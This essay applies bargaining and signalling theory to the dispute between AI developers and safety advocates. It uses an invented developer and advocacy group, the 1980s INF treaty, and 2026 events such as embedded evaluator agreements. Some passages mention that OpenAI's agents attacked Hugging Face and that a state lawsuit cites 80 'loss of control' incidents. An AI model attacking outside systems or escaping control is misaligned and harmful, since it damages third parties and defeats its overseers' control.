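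Funding can change this verdict. If Open Record accepts the published tests and then gives its funds to Full Stop, that seems no different from signing Full Stop's demand, and Larkfield could fairly call it an escalation. The case is harder when one donor funds both groups. Donors ordinarily spread money across a movement, but moving it to the group with the larger demand just after a company has conceded looks like a decision to ask for more. Baron's participants moved their money before the companies made any offer, so they were making a threat rather than responding to a concession.

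Developers have a radical flank too. A company that proposes a weak federal law looks more reasonable beside a campaign for no regulation at all, and Brennan and colleagues warned in 2025 that this comparison would make a weak law hard to resist. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, the company defended the gift as personal. A moderate advocacy group would use the same defence if its president were funding a campaign to shut the companies down.

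## How can a bargaining position be told from a sincere one?

An advocate who demands a halt to AI development may want one, or may want outside audits and expect developers to bargain down to them. A developer that opposes every safety bill may think they are all harmful, or may be holding out for a weaker one. Each side accuses the other of posturing, which is hard to check because someone who postures well acts the same as someone who is sincere.

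### The advantage of seeming immovable

Someone who will never yield has an advantage in a negotiation, since the other side must accept his terms or go without a deal. Flexible people therefore gain by imitating him. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models a negotiation in which a few bargainers are obstinate. Each of them always demands a fixed share, accepts any offer at least that good, and refuses all others. Everyone else is flexible and begins by choosing which kind of obstinate person to imitate. After that, showing any flexibility amounts to surrender, because the opponent then knows that he only has to wait. So both sides hold out, and the delay leaves both worse off.

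Suppose a deal between the invented Larkfield and Open Record would bring 10 units of benefit to share, and each side demands 6. Whoever gives way gets 4. Each month of delay reduces what a side stands to get by 5%. If Open Record waits a month instead of taking its 4, it loses 0.2. Larkfield giving way would bring it 2 more, so it breaks even if there is a 10% chance of that happening during the month. The same is true for Larkfield. In the model, each side therefore gives way at a rate of about 10% a month, which is just enough to keep the other waiting.

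If each side initially thinks there is a 10% chance the other is obstinate, the standoff can last 23 months. Anyone who holds out longer than that really is obstinate, but until then nobody can tell. If Open Record has a slightly more stubborn reputation, so that Larkfield puts the chance that Open Record is obstinate at 20%, Larkfield gives way on the first day half the time. People work hard to look immovable because a small difference in reputation has such a large effect.

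Asking for more doesn't have the same effect. If Open Record demands 8 instead of 6, and each side again has a 10% chance of being obstinate, Open Record gives way on the first day about two times in three. This is because Larkfield would get only 2 by yielding, so it loses little by waiting.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran this game in a laboratory and found that people did copy the obstinate types the researchers had built into it. Some participants instead opened by accommodating the other side, which the theory doesn't require.

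Obstinate people in the model are sincere in one sense, because they would accept exactly what they ask for. But sincere people in real disputes often compromise. An advocate who wants a halt may still accept audits as better than nothing, and a developer would be wrong to later call the demand for a halt a bluff. Holding out also doesn't prove that a demand is sincere.

### Paying to be believed

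Behaviour that requires a sacrifice is harder to fake. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by spending money or moving troops in advance, or tie his hands by making a threat so publicly that his own people will punish him if he backs down. Larkfield sinks costs if it hires fifty safety researchers, and ties its hands if it announces that it will publish its tests on 1 June.

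In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. He conceded that real crises don't always follow this logic. One reason may be that many actions send both kinds of signal at once. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) showed that mobilising an army both costs money and improves the odds of winning, and that bluffing becomes possible again when a signal has both effects.

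Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds costs that fall due later whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a military base, and costs that a party pays now and gets back if it keeps its word. It compares the second kind to packing your bags before threatening to move out. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to imagine that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and told them how much the threat had cost on a scale from 0 to 10. They found a threat that cost 10 clearly more believable than a free one, but a threat that cost 2 was more believable only if the country would recover the cost by carrying out the threat. The experiment measured beliefs about unnamed countries, so it doesn't show that those beliefs would be right.

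Small sacrifices by developers or advocates probably won't convince many people. A developer that lets in outside evaluators before any law requires them might be an exception. It has already taken on part of the law's burden, which makes its support for the law more believable. But a suspicious rival could see that support as self-serving, since the law would now be a heavier burden on everyone else.

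### What to look for

A party that asks for the same thing year after year may be sincere, but a party faking sincerity would do that too. Keeping the same position in front of different audiences is harder to fake, because a party that is faking wants something different from each of them. Private documents that become public are therefore good evidence, since they can show whether a party said the same thing in private.

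In October 2026 *Politico* published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, the draft gave the government only a narrow power to block a model. There had to be a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it had to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was.

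Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put proposals from June into legal language, and that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that when a company circulates a bill, the bill is what the company is asking for. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino's explanation accounts for the missing speed limits, but it does less to explain the narrow blocking power, since Amodei had asked for a broader one in June. Still, lobbyists may ask only for what they think Congress will pass, so a gap between public and private requests isn't proof of bad faith.

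A sincere party can usually say what would make it stop. Americans for Responsible Innovation did so when it said it opposed preemption as long as there were no strong federal guardrails. A party that is only bargaining can state a condition too, but it takes a risk if outsiders can check the condition, because somebody might meet it. Many conditions in this dispute let the party that set them decide whether they have been met. PauseAI wants a halt until "we" know how to build powerful AI safely, but doesn't define who decides. Common Dreams quotes Amodei as writing in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, and only Anthropic can know whether it believes that.

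Another test is whether a party's demand matches what its reasons imply. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz sent California a letter listing flaws in SB 1047, many of them fixable. A firm that objected only to fixable flaws could be expected to support a better bill, or at least stay silent. But the firm's founders later financed a fund that fights for a single national approach, which those flaws don't explain. The letter also raised a constitutional objection, which fits that campaign better and so may have been the main reason. Clever people can find a reason for any demand after making it, so reasons are stronger evidence of sincerity when the party gave them before the demand.

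People who make a demand sincerely should be willing to ask for more or less as the evidence changes. Mowshowitz wanted more from developers after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but a strategic bargainer would also have used the attack to ask for more. Giving ground in response to inconvenient evidence is a stronger sign of sincerity. The researchers Williams and Freund did this when they concluded that Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge, which they had first disliked, was better than the alternatives. Such cases are rare partly because recent news about AI has been alarming, so advocates have had little reason to ask for less.

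### Granting the whole demand

The remaining test is to give a party everything it asked for and see whether it keeps campaigning. Suppose ten sincere groups and ten strategic ones each get their demands in full. Two of the sincere groups keep campaigning, perhaps because a new problem has turned up. Eight of the strategic groups also continue, because they have learned that more is available or because they never much wanted what they asked for. Eight of the ten groups still campaigning are strategic, so the chance that a group is strategic rises from 50% to 80% if it continues and falls to 20% if it stops.

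Now suppose each group gets half of what it asked for. All twenty keep pressing their demands, the sincere ones because they still want the other half. The chance that any given group is strategic stays at 50%, so the concession doesn't help tell the two kinds apart. Most concessions in the AI dispute have been partial in this way.

Starting beliefs also matter. Someone who initially thought only one group in ten was strategic would put the chance that a group was strategic at 31% after seeing it carry on, which is far from conclusive.

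The figure of eight in ten is an assumption, and it fits some strategic demands better than others. A haggler who asks for 100, hopes for 60 and gets 100 has every reason to be satisfied. So does someone using the door-in-the-face technique whose large request is accepted. The test can't distinguish strategic groups from sincere ones if both stop equally often. It works best on people who made a demand because they expected a refusal.

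The veto of SB 1047 was the closest any side in the AI dispute came to getting everything it asked for. If Meta and Google then sought the ten-year ban on state AI laws, as the press reported, they are the 80% case.

### The offer that Gorbachev accepted

Nuclear arms control offers a fuller test. In 1979 NATO planned to base 572 medium-range missiles in Western Europe to counter the Soviet Union's new SS-20s, and large protests followed. On 18 November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the plan if the Soviets gave up all their medium-range missiles, an offer that became known as the "zero option" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option*). The Soviets already had about 1,100 warheads in place, while Reagan was offering to cancel a deployment that had not yet happened.

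Several officials later said that the offer was meant to be refused. In Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Thomas Graham of the American arms control agency calls it "a formula for stalemate", meant to let the missile deployment go ahead. Douglas MacEachin of the CIA recalled that some of its designers believed the Soviets would never accept it. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who devised it, said that his boss, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger, hesitated at first because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it". American negotiators had no fallback position. The offer also answered the protesters in their own terms, and one diplomat joked that the government had taken the idea from their banners.

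Wittner acknowledges in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that other officials denied anyone had designed the offer to fail. The historian Ronald Granieri argues in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that Reagan himself detested nuclear weapons and wanted zero. Reagan also gave an innocent explanation for the missing fallback in his diary: "We can't keep changing our proposals every time they say nyet." As Abreu and Gul's theory implies, refusing to budge looked the same whether a negotiator wanted a deal at zero or no deal at all.

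NATO began installing its missiles in 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and moved towards zero in stages. At first he insisted that the United States also limit its missile defence programme. He dropped that condition on 28 February 1987, according to ADST's *The INF Treaty Part II* (2016), which collects diplomats' recollections. He later agreed to include the Soviets' new SS-23 missiles as well, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The people who had made or defended the offer then had to decide how to respond to his acceptance.

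| Person | In 1981 | In 1987 and 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | Made the offer | Signed the treaty and defended it against his party's right wing |
| Caspar Weinberger | Worried at first about a Soviet yes, by Perle's account, then backed the offer | Endorsed the treaty and pointed out that he had proposed it |
| Richard Perle | Devised the offer and didn't mind that the Soviets would refuse it | Cautiously welcomed the yes, asked for more, and backed ratification while seeking changes |
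| Alexander Haig, secretary of state until 1982 | Argued against the offer in private and supported it in public | Opposed the treaty |

Reagan passes the test easily. On the figures assumed above, his acceptance would cut the chance that he had been posturing from 50% to 20%. Haig's opposition in 1987 matches what he had argued in private, so his public support in between was probably out of loyalty. Time's *An Offer They Can Refuse* notes that George Bush liked to remind Haig of that support.

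Perle's case is harder because he did keep making demands. He pressed for removing the missiles that Gorbachev wanted to keep in Asia, and told WGBH, an American broadcaster, that letting them stay had been a foolish mistake. The 1981 offer had covered Asia, so he was only restating it. *The Danger of Arms Control*, by Evans-Pritchard, reports that in March 1987 he also insisted on including shorter-range missiles. That looks like an escalation if the original offer covered only medium-range ones.

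Early in 1988 Richard Perle supported ratifying the INF Treaty but urged the Senate to amend it so that the United States could keep cruise missiles without nuclear warheads. Officials replied that this would mean renegotiating with the Soviets and could wreck the agreement. But the Los Angeles Times' *Perle Backs Non-Nuclear Cruise Missiles* also reports that he had opposed banning these missiles throughout his time in government, so he wasn't inventing an objection to escape his own proposal.

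Evans-Pritchard thought that Perle had "unintentionally tied himself to the mast" and could hardly oppose his own idea. Fearon's account of tied hands predicts this, since backing away from a famous public offer is embarrassing. That embarrassment also weakens the test of sincerity, because a cynic may go through with a deal he never wanted in order to avoid it.

The Soviet acceptance also came late. By March 1987 the United States had 108 Pershing II missiles and 208 cruise missiles in Europe, so accepting zero meant scrapping deployed weapons, whereas in 1981 it had meant cancelling a plan. Someone who sincerely favoured the trade in 1981 could reasonably object to it six years later. Four of the six Republican candidates for president opposed the treaty in late 1987, according to *America's Conservatives Mustn't Block the Fruits of Peace Through Strength* in the Los Angeles Times, and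 a Heritage Foundation paper complained that Gorbachev was calling "NATO's bluff". Most of these critics hadn't made the offer themselves, so their opposition doesn't show whether the people who made it were sincere. In May 1988 the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

Some Soviets were cynical too. The National Security Archive reports that the people who drafted Gorbachev's 1986 plan to abolish all nuclear weapons thought the United States was almost certain to refuse, and expected to win propaganda points when it did.

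Governments, like protest movements, contain people with different motives. Reagan probably supported the zero option sincerely, while some of his staff probably supported it for strategic reasons. Gorbachev accepted the offer without having to settle which of them was in charge, and both sides destroyed the missiles it covered.

### Calling a developer's bluff

On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei's call for pacing, the investor and Trump adviser David Sacks tried something similar on AI developers. He wrote that if Anthropic and OpenAI thought their unreleased models dangerous enough to warrant a slowdown, they should slow down, since they set the pace. If they demanded their preferred regulations in return, he added, it would look like blackmail. He said in advance that a slowdown would earn the companies goodwill, but "if you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory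 capture", according to Asianet Newsable. Regulatory capture means companies shaping rules to suit themselves. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, took the post as a decisive challenge.

The test is weak because a sincere company could also fail it. Amodei says he fears a race in which careless rivals overtake anyone who stops alone. Suppose a sincere company would slow down by itself 3 times in 10 and a strategic one 1 time in 10. If a company doesn't slow down, the chance that it is strategic rises only from 50% to 56%, which is too little to justify Sacks's "we'll know." A slowdown would be stronger evidence, since it would cut the chance to 25%.

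He also undercut that result in the same post. He argued that after the Hugging Face attack, trading some power for reliability was good business, and that the companies faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If he is right, a strategic company would slow down about as often as a sincere one, so either answer would be weak evidence of whether a company was sincere.

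Anthropic has since met part of the challenge by voluntarily delaying its next training run and planning a 14-day wait before using new models in AI research. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), in a Greek technology magazine, notes that this wait is shorter than the one Amodei wants lawmakers to impose. A company that fears being overtaken would behave this way, but so would one that wants credit without giving up much.

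The same questions apply to Sacks. His position has been consistent. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed a new AI regulator before the essay and argued after it that product liability law should discipline the companies instead. But he promised only goodwill "for the next conversation" and didn't say which regulation, if any, he would then accept. He also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and if he thinks the danger is exaggerated, he risks nothing by daring others to act on it.

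Charlie Bullock of LawAI offered Anthropic a better test on 30 November. He proposed that people write the strong federal bill described in Amodei's second essay, and that Anthropic then publicly support or oppose it. He predicted that the company would keep vigorously opposing strong laws, but said he would love to be wrong. A federal bill removes Amodei's main excuse because it would bind Anthropic's rivals too. Like Gorbachev, Bullock would be accepting the other side's terms, so Anthropic couldn't easily complain that he had changed his demands.

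Anthropic could support the bill because it expects Congress to reject it, much as some of Reagan's officials liked an offer that Moscow would refuse. Suppose that a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, and that a sincere company backs the bill 8 times in 10 whatever its prospects. A strategic company might back it 4 times in 10 when it has no hope of passing, but only 1 time in 10 when it is close to passing. There is then a 33% chance that a company backing a hopeless bill is strategic, and an 11% chance if the bill is close to passing. Bullock seems to see the problem, since he said he wanted Anthropic to put significant resources into such bills as well as its name. People could still disagree about what counts as "strong". If the drafters add provisions that Amodei never proposed, Anthropic's refusal to back the bill won't show whether it was sincere.

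### Do company leaders mean their warnings?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects as clearly false critics' common claims that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to get rules that shut out smaller rivals. He first cites people with nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent modern AI. Hinton is a weaker example of an outsider, because he worked at Google until 2023, when he quit to warn people full-time.

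Alexander's best evidence is the timing. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He had no job in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he worried about a race in which developers would let safety slide, and hoped that they could learn to cooperate. He hadn't yet founded Anthropic at either time, so he can't have invented these fears to promote it. His requests in September 2026 included a form of the cooperation he had hoped for in 2017, an agreement among rival companies on safety standards.

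Timing is weaker evidence about the remedies people propose than about whether their fears are sincere. Amodei can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that Anthropic would find easy to meet, without noticing that his preference suits the company. Alexander therefore has good grounds to reject the claim that the companies made up the danger, but goes too far in treating regulatory capture as equally refuted. A law professor or lobbyist would ask who benefits from a bill, and the answer doesn't depend on whether its author is sincere.

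The evidence also covers some leaders better than others. Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017, proposed a coalition of AI developers that would work with an international body modelled on NATO. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is one person's memory of an old argument, but Brockman has since funded a group that fights AI rules while his company's executives called for them, so he has been less consistent across audiences than Amodei.

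### Advocates under the same tests

Some advocates have risked or given up large sums of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. These are large sunk costs of the kind that people in Quek's experiment found convincing, and someone who didn't believe in the danger would have been foolish to take them on.

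The sacrifice shows that Kokotajlo fears AI. It doesn't show whether the waiting periods his group has praised would satisfy him, since leaving a job doesn't bind anyone to stop campaigning. A dramatic resignation also brings attention, and someone who has built a career on a warning may find it painful to withdraw it. Developers' employees, by contrast, have a reason to find the danger manageable, because they own shares.

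Groups that want a ban do well on some of the tests of sincerity. People who believe superintelligence could kill everyone would be expected to want a ban, and PauseAI and MIRI have consistently asked every audience for a halt. PauseAI's 2024 proposal also plans for its demand being met by describing the treaty and the agency that would approve training runs. A group hoping for refusal would have little reason to work out those details.

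They do worse on stopping conditions and new evidence. PauseAI drew its line at GPT-4, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models without the catastrophe it fears. Its supporters can answer that they claimed only that nobody knew how to make such systems safe, not that the next model would cause disaster, and the break-ins of 2026 help their case. But they could give the same answer after almost any outcome short of catastrophe. A developer who suspects the group of wanting a halt for its own sake could ask it to state in writing what result would persuade it to move the line, and which outside body could judge whether researchers had achieved it.

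## What makes a concession hold?

A developer and an advocacy group can both be sincere and still fail to settle, because each has to act now on a promise about what the other will do later. Larkfield, the invented developer, may be willing to publish its safety tests if the campaign against it then stops. Open Record may be willing to stop its campaign if Larkfield keeps publishing.

### Threats need a promise attached

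In 1966 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat gives someone a choice only if it comes with a promise not to carry it out if they comply. "One more step and I shoot" works because the listener also understands "And if you stop I won't". Schelling thought this promise was harder to believe when the threat was meant to make someone act rather than stop. A man who moves back a mile at gunpoint can't tell whether the gunman will want a second mile, unless the gunman has a long record of keeping his word.

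Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, used a similar idea to explain why strong states often fail to get their way with weak ones. A weak state may refuse a demand it could meet because giving in would make it look easy to push around. The strong state could ask for less or offer something in return, but Sechser argues that its strength leads it to underestimate what the weak state would lose. His example is Finland, which refused Soviet demands in 1939 and then had to fight a far larger neighbour. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, examined more than 200 threats and found that states making threats succeeded more often when something limited their ability to make more. That fits his theory, though states with such limits may also ask for less.

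In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro think a target may refuse for a simpler reason: if it expects another demand whatever it does, it might as well keep what it has for now. They asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imagined crisis in which China demanded islands that Japan administers and promised peaceful relations in return. They varied which side had the stronger forces, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or demanded more afterwards.

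People who read that China had kept the earlier deal were more likely to believe its promise and about 13% less willing to resist. They found its threat just as believable, so keeping the deal didn't make China look weak. Military superiority made the threat more believable and the promise less so, but its effect on the threat was about twice as large. The effects were modest, and governments might react differently from members of the public. Cebul and colleagues expect assurance to matter most when later disputes would resemble the current one. AI safety demands often resemble each other in this way, since a developer's answer on publishing tests is a fair guide to its answer on audits.

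The political scientist Reid Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma: the steps that make a threat more believable make the promise of restraint less so. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his 2025 book, he gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies:

- It faces several demands backed by the same punishment, so meeting one brings no relief.
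- It faces several challengers, and satisfying one doesn't stop the others.
- Its concession would tell the challenger something new, which could lead to another demand.

Pauly studied attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show that he stopped making concessions once he concluded that nothing would end the sanctions on Iraq. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, after the Obama administration separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy.

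Four cases are too few to show how often assurance matters. Iran had also scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under military threat alone, though only partly. Two of the assurances that worked at first later failed. Western aircraft helped to topple Libya's Muammar Qaddafi eight years after he gave up his programme, and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018.

Pauly's account of the American oil embargo on Japan comes closest to what developers fear. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's conclusion, he recounts that Japan's ambassador offered significant concessions in August 1941, and President Roosevelt then added two conditions. In November, when the ambassador was again prepared to comply, Roosevelt made ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and went to war. Pauly grants that no theory of coercion fully explains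 that decision by a fanatical military government.

### Why assurance is hard to give in the AI dispute

Each of Pauly's three reasons applies to Larkfield. Suppose ten groups could campaign for outside audits once Larkfield publishes its tests, and each has a 20% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. With the earlier figures, that is just high enough for Larkfield to do better by refusing to publish, even though each group could honestly say it would probably leave the company alone. The chance would be lower if the groups followed one another's lead. OpenAI faced this problem in November 2026, when four nonprofits sued it after it had paused training its most capable models.

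A promise to ask for nothing more also has to hold up as AI advances. Open Record might promise to be satisfied as long as Larkfield's safeguards match what its models can do. It could keep that promise exactly, and Larkfield would still have to spend more with every release.

Advocates have as much reason to doubt developers. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before the pledge ever required a pause, and even a company that keeps such a pledge can't stop its rivals from continuing the work it paused. A group that ends its campaign in return for a promise may have to rebuild that campaign if the company changes its policy.

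A side's strength also affects whether a concession holds. Going by Cebul and colleagues' results, a small campaign group should find it easier to convince people that it will stop if its demands are met than that it can do much harm. The largest developers can finance election campaigns, so lawmakers should find their threats easier to believe than their promises to stop.

### Promising to stop if everyone else does

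In September 2025 two men went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Guido Reichstadter, outside Anthropic, wanted an immediate halt to the development of leading models, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*. Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind in London, began with a broad appeal to the company's managers and staff to do all they could to stop the AI race. Remmelt (2025) reposted his appeal in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*.

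Within days, Trazzi made a narrower request. In an open letter to Demis Hassabis, quoted in the magazine Dazed, he asked for a public statement that DeepMind would stop developing its most advanced models if its main Western and Chinese rivals stopped too. That condition addresses the usual objection that a company that stops alone will be overtaken, and anyone can check whether Hassabis has made the statement.

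Neither company responded immediately. By March 2026 Hassabis and Amodei had both said they would slow down if others did, which is close to what Trazzi wanted, though he wanted a halt. One critic of the strike had argued that the companies would never all agree unless the American government told them to. If the critic was right, the statement Trazzi wanted from Hassabis would do little more than reveal DeepMind's position, and Trazzi might have done better to demand that Hassabis ask governments to stop everyone.

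A conditional promise can also be worded so that nobody ever has to act on it. If four developers each promise to halt once the other three have halted, all four can keep their promises forever without halting, because each is waiting for the others. They would need to agree on a date to stop together and have someone confirm that they had. Under Trazzi's version, a single company in America or China can also release all the others by refusing.

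A conditional pledge therefore helps with a developer's fear of its rivals, but advocates still can't tell whether the company would honour it, and the company still doesn't know what advocates would want next. Such pledges may be most useful for showing governments which companies say they would accept a rule that binds everyone.

### Letting outsiders check

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both promised to give embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access to their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything behind its safety decisions, because some of the material would help malicious people or competitors. The company therefore shows that material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

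Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms at OpenAI, mainly those that Apollo described.

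| Matter | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with company laptops and office space | Six people from Apollo for four months; a six-week pilot for Transluce |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff it hasn't approved |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Chosen models, data and documents, without the staff messaging system |
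| What the company can redact | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining redactions | METR can describe them and say whether it thinks them justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

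Outside reviewers with less access had already influenced Anthropic. For its review of the company's February Risk Report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines its updated review anticipated.

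In November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new terms, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The public learned an uncomfortable conclusion but had to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

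Critics were less satisfied with OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors couldn't read staff messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). METR will examine only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but noted that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October said the company was walking back Altman's promise.

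OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more staff. The pilots are also longer than the outside investigation that followed the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, whose analysis was often wrong. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the criticism about access doesn't depend on the magazine's reporting, since OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

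These complaints aren't escalation. Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and the critics were asking him to provide it.

Inspection helps with advocates' doubts but can worsen developers'. An evaluator who reads staff messages will find problems nobody had asked about, and each could lead to a new demand. This is the third reason Pauly gives for refusing a demand, and it may partly explain OpenAI's narrow terms. Britain and the United States eased a similar fear in their bargaining with Libya by showing Qaddafi what they already knew about his nuclear suppliers. Advocates could start from publicly known incidents, as METR did when it asked OpenAI for access to internal incidents and used the Hugging Face attack as its example.

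### Making the promise to an attorney general

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring shows what changes when a public official can enforce a promise. A nonprofit had controlled the company since its early years. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have owned shares but lost control.

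In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, law professors and others wrote an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both officials supervise charities in their states. The group asked them to keep the nonprofit in control and listed protections that OpenAI's restructuring plan would weaken or remove, including limits on investors' profits and a legal duty to put the charitable mission first.

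On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and said it had reached this decision after talking to both attorneys general. The organisers wrote again a week later, arguing that a nonprofit which only chose the company's directors would have less power than the existing one, and asking for the other protections as well. Most of these protections were on their April list, so the organisers were mostly restating the part of their demand that OpenAI hadn't met, though OpenAI could have felt that they had accepted its concession and then asked for more.

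The attorneys general announced in October that they would not oppose a revised plan, and OpenAI accepted binding conditions. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model. But the plan removed the limits on investors' profits and left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the shares.

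Public Citizen still objected, saying that the nonprofit's control was illusory because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen had wanted the charity's assets moved to an independent foundation, while other critics wanted the charity to stay in charge of the company. OpenAI couldn't have satisfied both groups, and Public Citizen's objection was not an escalation of its earlier demand.

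Legal conditions address advocates' doubts better than a company policy does, because the company can't rewrite them alone and an official can enforce them in court. They also gave OpenAI some assurance, though only about its restructuring, because the two officials best placed to block it had agreed to let it go ahead. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' behaviour, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit raised a new matter and new facts, since most of the incidents OpenAI has disclosed took place after the October agreement.

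### Saying in advance what would be enough

These remedies do little about a developer's main worry, which is what advocates will ask for next. Advocates can ease that worry by stating what would satisfy them and stopping when they get it, as the cage-free campaigners did when a company signed. Americans for Responsible Innovation has done part of this by stating its condition on preemption, as Anthropic did in 2024 by listing the amendments it wanted to SB 1047.

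A stated standard also makes later complaints easier to judge. In October, METR published a proposal for properly assessing a developer's agents, which included giving assessors close to the access an employee studying the same questions would have. When OpenAI offered less, nobody had to argue about whether METR had raised its demands.

Progress in AI makes a permanent promise of this kind unwise. But Open Record could publish a schedule that asks for published tests now and outside audits once a model can carry out a cyberattack without help. Larkfield might dislike the audits, but it could plan for them, and the later request would not be a new demand. Open Record could also keep its demands separate, as the Iran negotiators did, so that publishing the tests ends the campaign about testing even if the two sides are still arguing about something else.

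A group's promise binds only that group, but Larkfield doesn't need every possible critic to make one. If five of the ten groups in the earlier example reliably commit to stopping, the chance that another group will demand audits falls from 89% to 67%. Larkfield would then lose about 4 units on average by publishing the tests, compared with 5 by enduring a campaign, so it would publish.
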